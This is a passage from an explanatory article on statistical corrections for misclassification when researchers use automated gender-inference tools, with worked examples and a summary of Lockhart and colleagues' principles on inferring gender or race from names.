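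This works even if the program is inaccurate, whatever pattern its mistakes follow. But the sample and the other users have to come from the same population, and the program must have been trained on other data. In tests on existing datasets, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured how many trusted labels a researcher would need to reach a conclusion. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, a researcher would need 189 labels with the combined method and 449 without the predictions. The reduction was smaller for a question about gene expression (764 labels instead of 900). In all their applications, treating the predictions as the truth gave an interval that missed the right answer.

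A poor program can make the estimate less precise than the sample alone. For the photo classifier in the engineering campaign, the variance of the mistakes is about 0.43, compared with 0.25 for gender itself, so the margin of error would be about a third wider than if the researchers had ignored the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version of the method that avoids this by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor.

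Karbasian and colleagues couldn't have applied the formula directly to their 1,434 labelled accounts, because they had used those accounts to train the classifier. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones, so the correction would be too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve this by training on part of the labelled data, measuring the mistakes on the rest, and then rotating the parts. This gives more precise results than setting some labels aside for training only. The labelled users in the campaign may also not have been a random sample, which this method wouldn't correct.

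The sample can also include more of the people whom programs often misread. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. It requires only that the researcher knows each case's chance of selection and that this chance is never zero. A researcher could check half of the users with Chinese names and 2% of everyone else. The method replaces each label with

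prediction + (true value − prediction) / chance of selection,

and leaves the prediction unchanged for users whom nobody checked. If the program labels a man female and he had a 2% chance of selection, his value becomes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.02 = −49. This is absurd for one person, but he stands for 50 similar men, and the other 49 still count as 1 each. The 50 values add up to zero, which is the right number of women.

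Egami and colleagues tested the method on texts. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On real data, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of misinformation's prevalence was biased by 9 points. With 100 trusted labels, the method removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the trusted labels alone. For toxic comments, which the model identified with only 57% accuracy, the method barely reduced the typical error (4.9 points, compared with 5.0).

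### Correcting a comparison

Egami and colleagues designed this version of their method for studies in which the program's label is the outcome variable. It would suit a study of the topics that attract women, but in most studies gender is the explanatory variable.

For a simple comparison, the researcher can correct the counts one at a time. In the last row of the short-hair example, the program labels 440 users female, and 88 of them post about engineering. A perfectly representative validation sample would show that the program missed another 60 women, 24 of whom post about engineering. The corrected rate is then (88 + 24) / (440 + 60) = 22.4% for women and (124 − 24) / (560 − 60) = 20% for men, so the gap has the right sign again. In practice, a sample of 500 users would contain only about 12 of the misclassified women who post about engineering, far too few to measure a gap of 2.4 points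 reliably.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose maximum likelihood adjustment for regressions with several variables. Applied to gender, it would fit three models at once. The main model describes how replies depend on gender and other variables. The error model describes how likely a "male" or "female" label is, given the person's true gender, replies and other variables. The third model estimates how likely each user is to be a woman. Users with a trusted label enter the calculation once, while everyone else enters twice, once as a woman and once as a man, with each copy weighted by how well it fits the three models.

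The researchers tested this method and three others in simulations, using an invented yes-or-no variable and a classifier that was only 72% to 74% accurate. The data had 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had trusted labels:

| Method | Explanatory variable, random mistakes | Explanatory variable, mistakes related to outcome | Outcome, random mistakes | Outcome, mistakes related to an explanatory variable |
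|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Biased | Wrong sign | Biased | Badly biased |
| Regression calibration | Works | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |
| Multiple imputation | Works | Works, less precisely | Fails | Fails |
| Correction from error rates alone | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Works | Works | Works | Works |

The fourth row is relevant to correcting a regression with a tool's published precision and recall. Those figures don't show whether the tool's mistakes are related to the outcome, and the method performed poorly when only a small part of the data had trusted labels.

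Maximum likelihood adjustment did best in a test designed by its developers, but it depends on a correct error model. If a tool misclassifies Chinese women more often and the error model leaves out the origin of names, the results can still be biased. Estimates from the trusted labels alone were unbiased in every simulation, though less precise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyze these labels first, since they may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, researchers should test whether the errors are related to the other variables, choose a correction that fits the result, and publish both the corrected and uncorrected results.

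All these corrections depend on trusted labels, which are hard to get for gender. Annotators who look at profiles may make the same mistakes as the program. In the short-hair example, the program counts 44% of users as women. If annotators also mistake half of the 60 misread women for men, the corrected share is 47% instead of the true 50%, and no statistical test on the same labels will reveal the remaining error.

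Asking users directly avoids this, but many won't answer. Only 14% of the scholars Lockhart and colleagues contacted took part. The researcher then knows each person's chance of being asked but not their chance of answering, so the correction's guarantees no longer hold. The correction may still help if people's reasons for answering are unrelated to their gender or to how the program classifies them.

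A survey can also estimate the share of users who are non-binary, though the program's labels add almost nothing to that estimate. If 2% of users are non-binary, a sample of 500 includes about ten of them, and the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points. A sample that size can give a rough estimate of their share, but it includes too few non-binary users to compare them with other groups.

### Lockhart and colleagues' recommendations

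Lockhart and colleagues offer five principles for inferring gender or race from names, and leave it to researchers to decide which ones suit their data and question:

1. Be willing to refuse. Researchers don't usually infer sexuality, disability or class from names, although they would find the information useful. Lockhart and colleagues think that inferring gender and race is rarely better justified.
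2. Match the method to the mechanism. Names suit studies of how other people treat someone, but not studies of identity or legal status.
3. Use knowledge of the particular population. In one Indonesian regency, for example, researchers could infer how religious families were from whether they chose Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names for their children. The same model would be useless in most other places.
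4. Work only with groups for which the tool is accurate. The study of journal decisions compared East Asian names with names of British origin, because names are a poor guide to whether an American is Black or white.
5. Report only totals, and check them against a survey of the people under study. Lockhart and colleagues could estimate the share of men among sociology authors this way, because their survey shows that the tool overcounts men and by how much.

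In research on gender, following the fourth principle by leaving out Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean names would remove many mistakes, but the findings would not cover the women whom the tools misclassify most often.

Lockhart and colleagues object to using inferred gender as an individual variable because the errors vary with race, disability and sexuality. Their objection would rule out most of the regressions in this field. Maximum likelihood adjustment partly addresses the problem because its error model can include these differences, but researchers need enough trusted labels in each group to estimate them. A random sample of 500 scholars from Lockhart and colleagues' survey would include fewer than 30 Chinese people, so researchers studying Chinese women would have to sample them separately.
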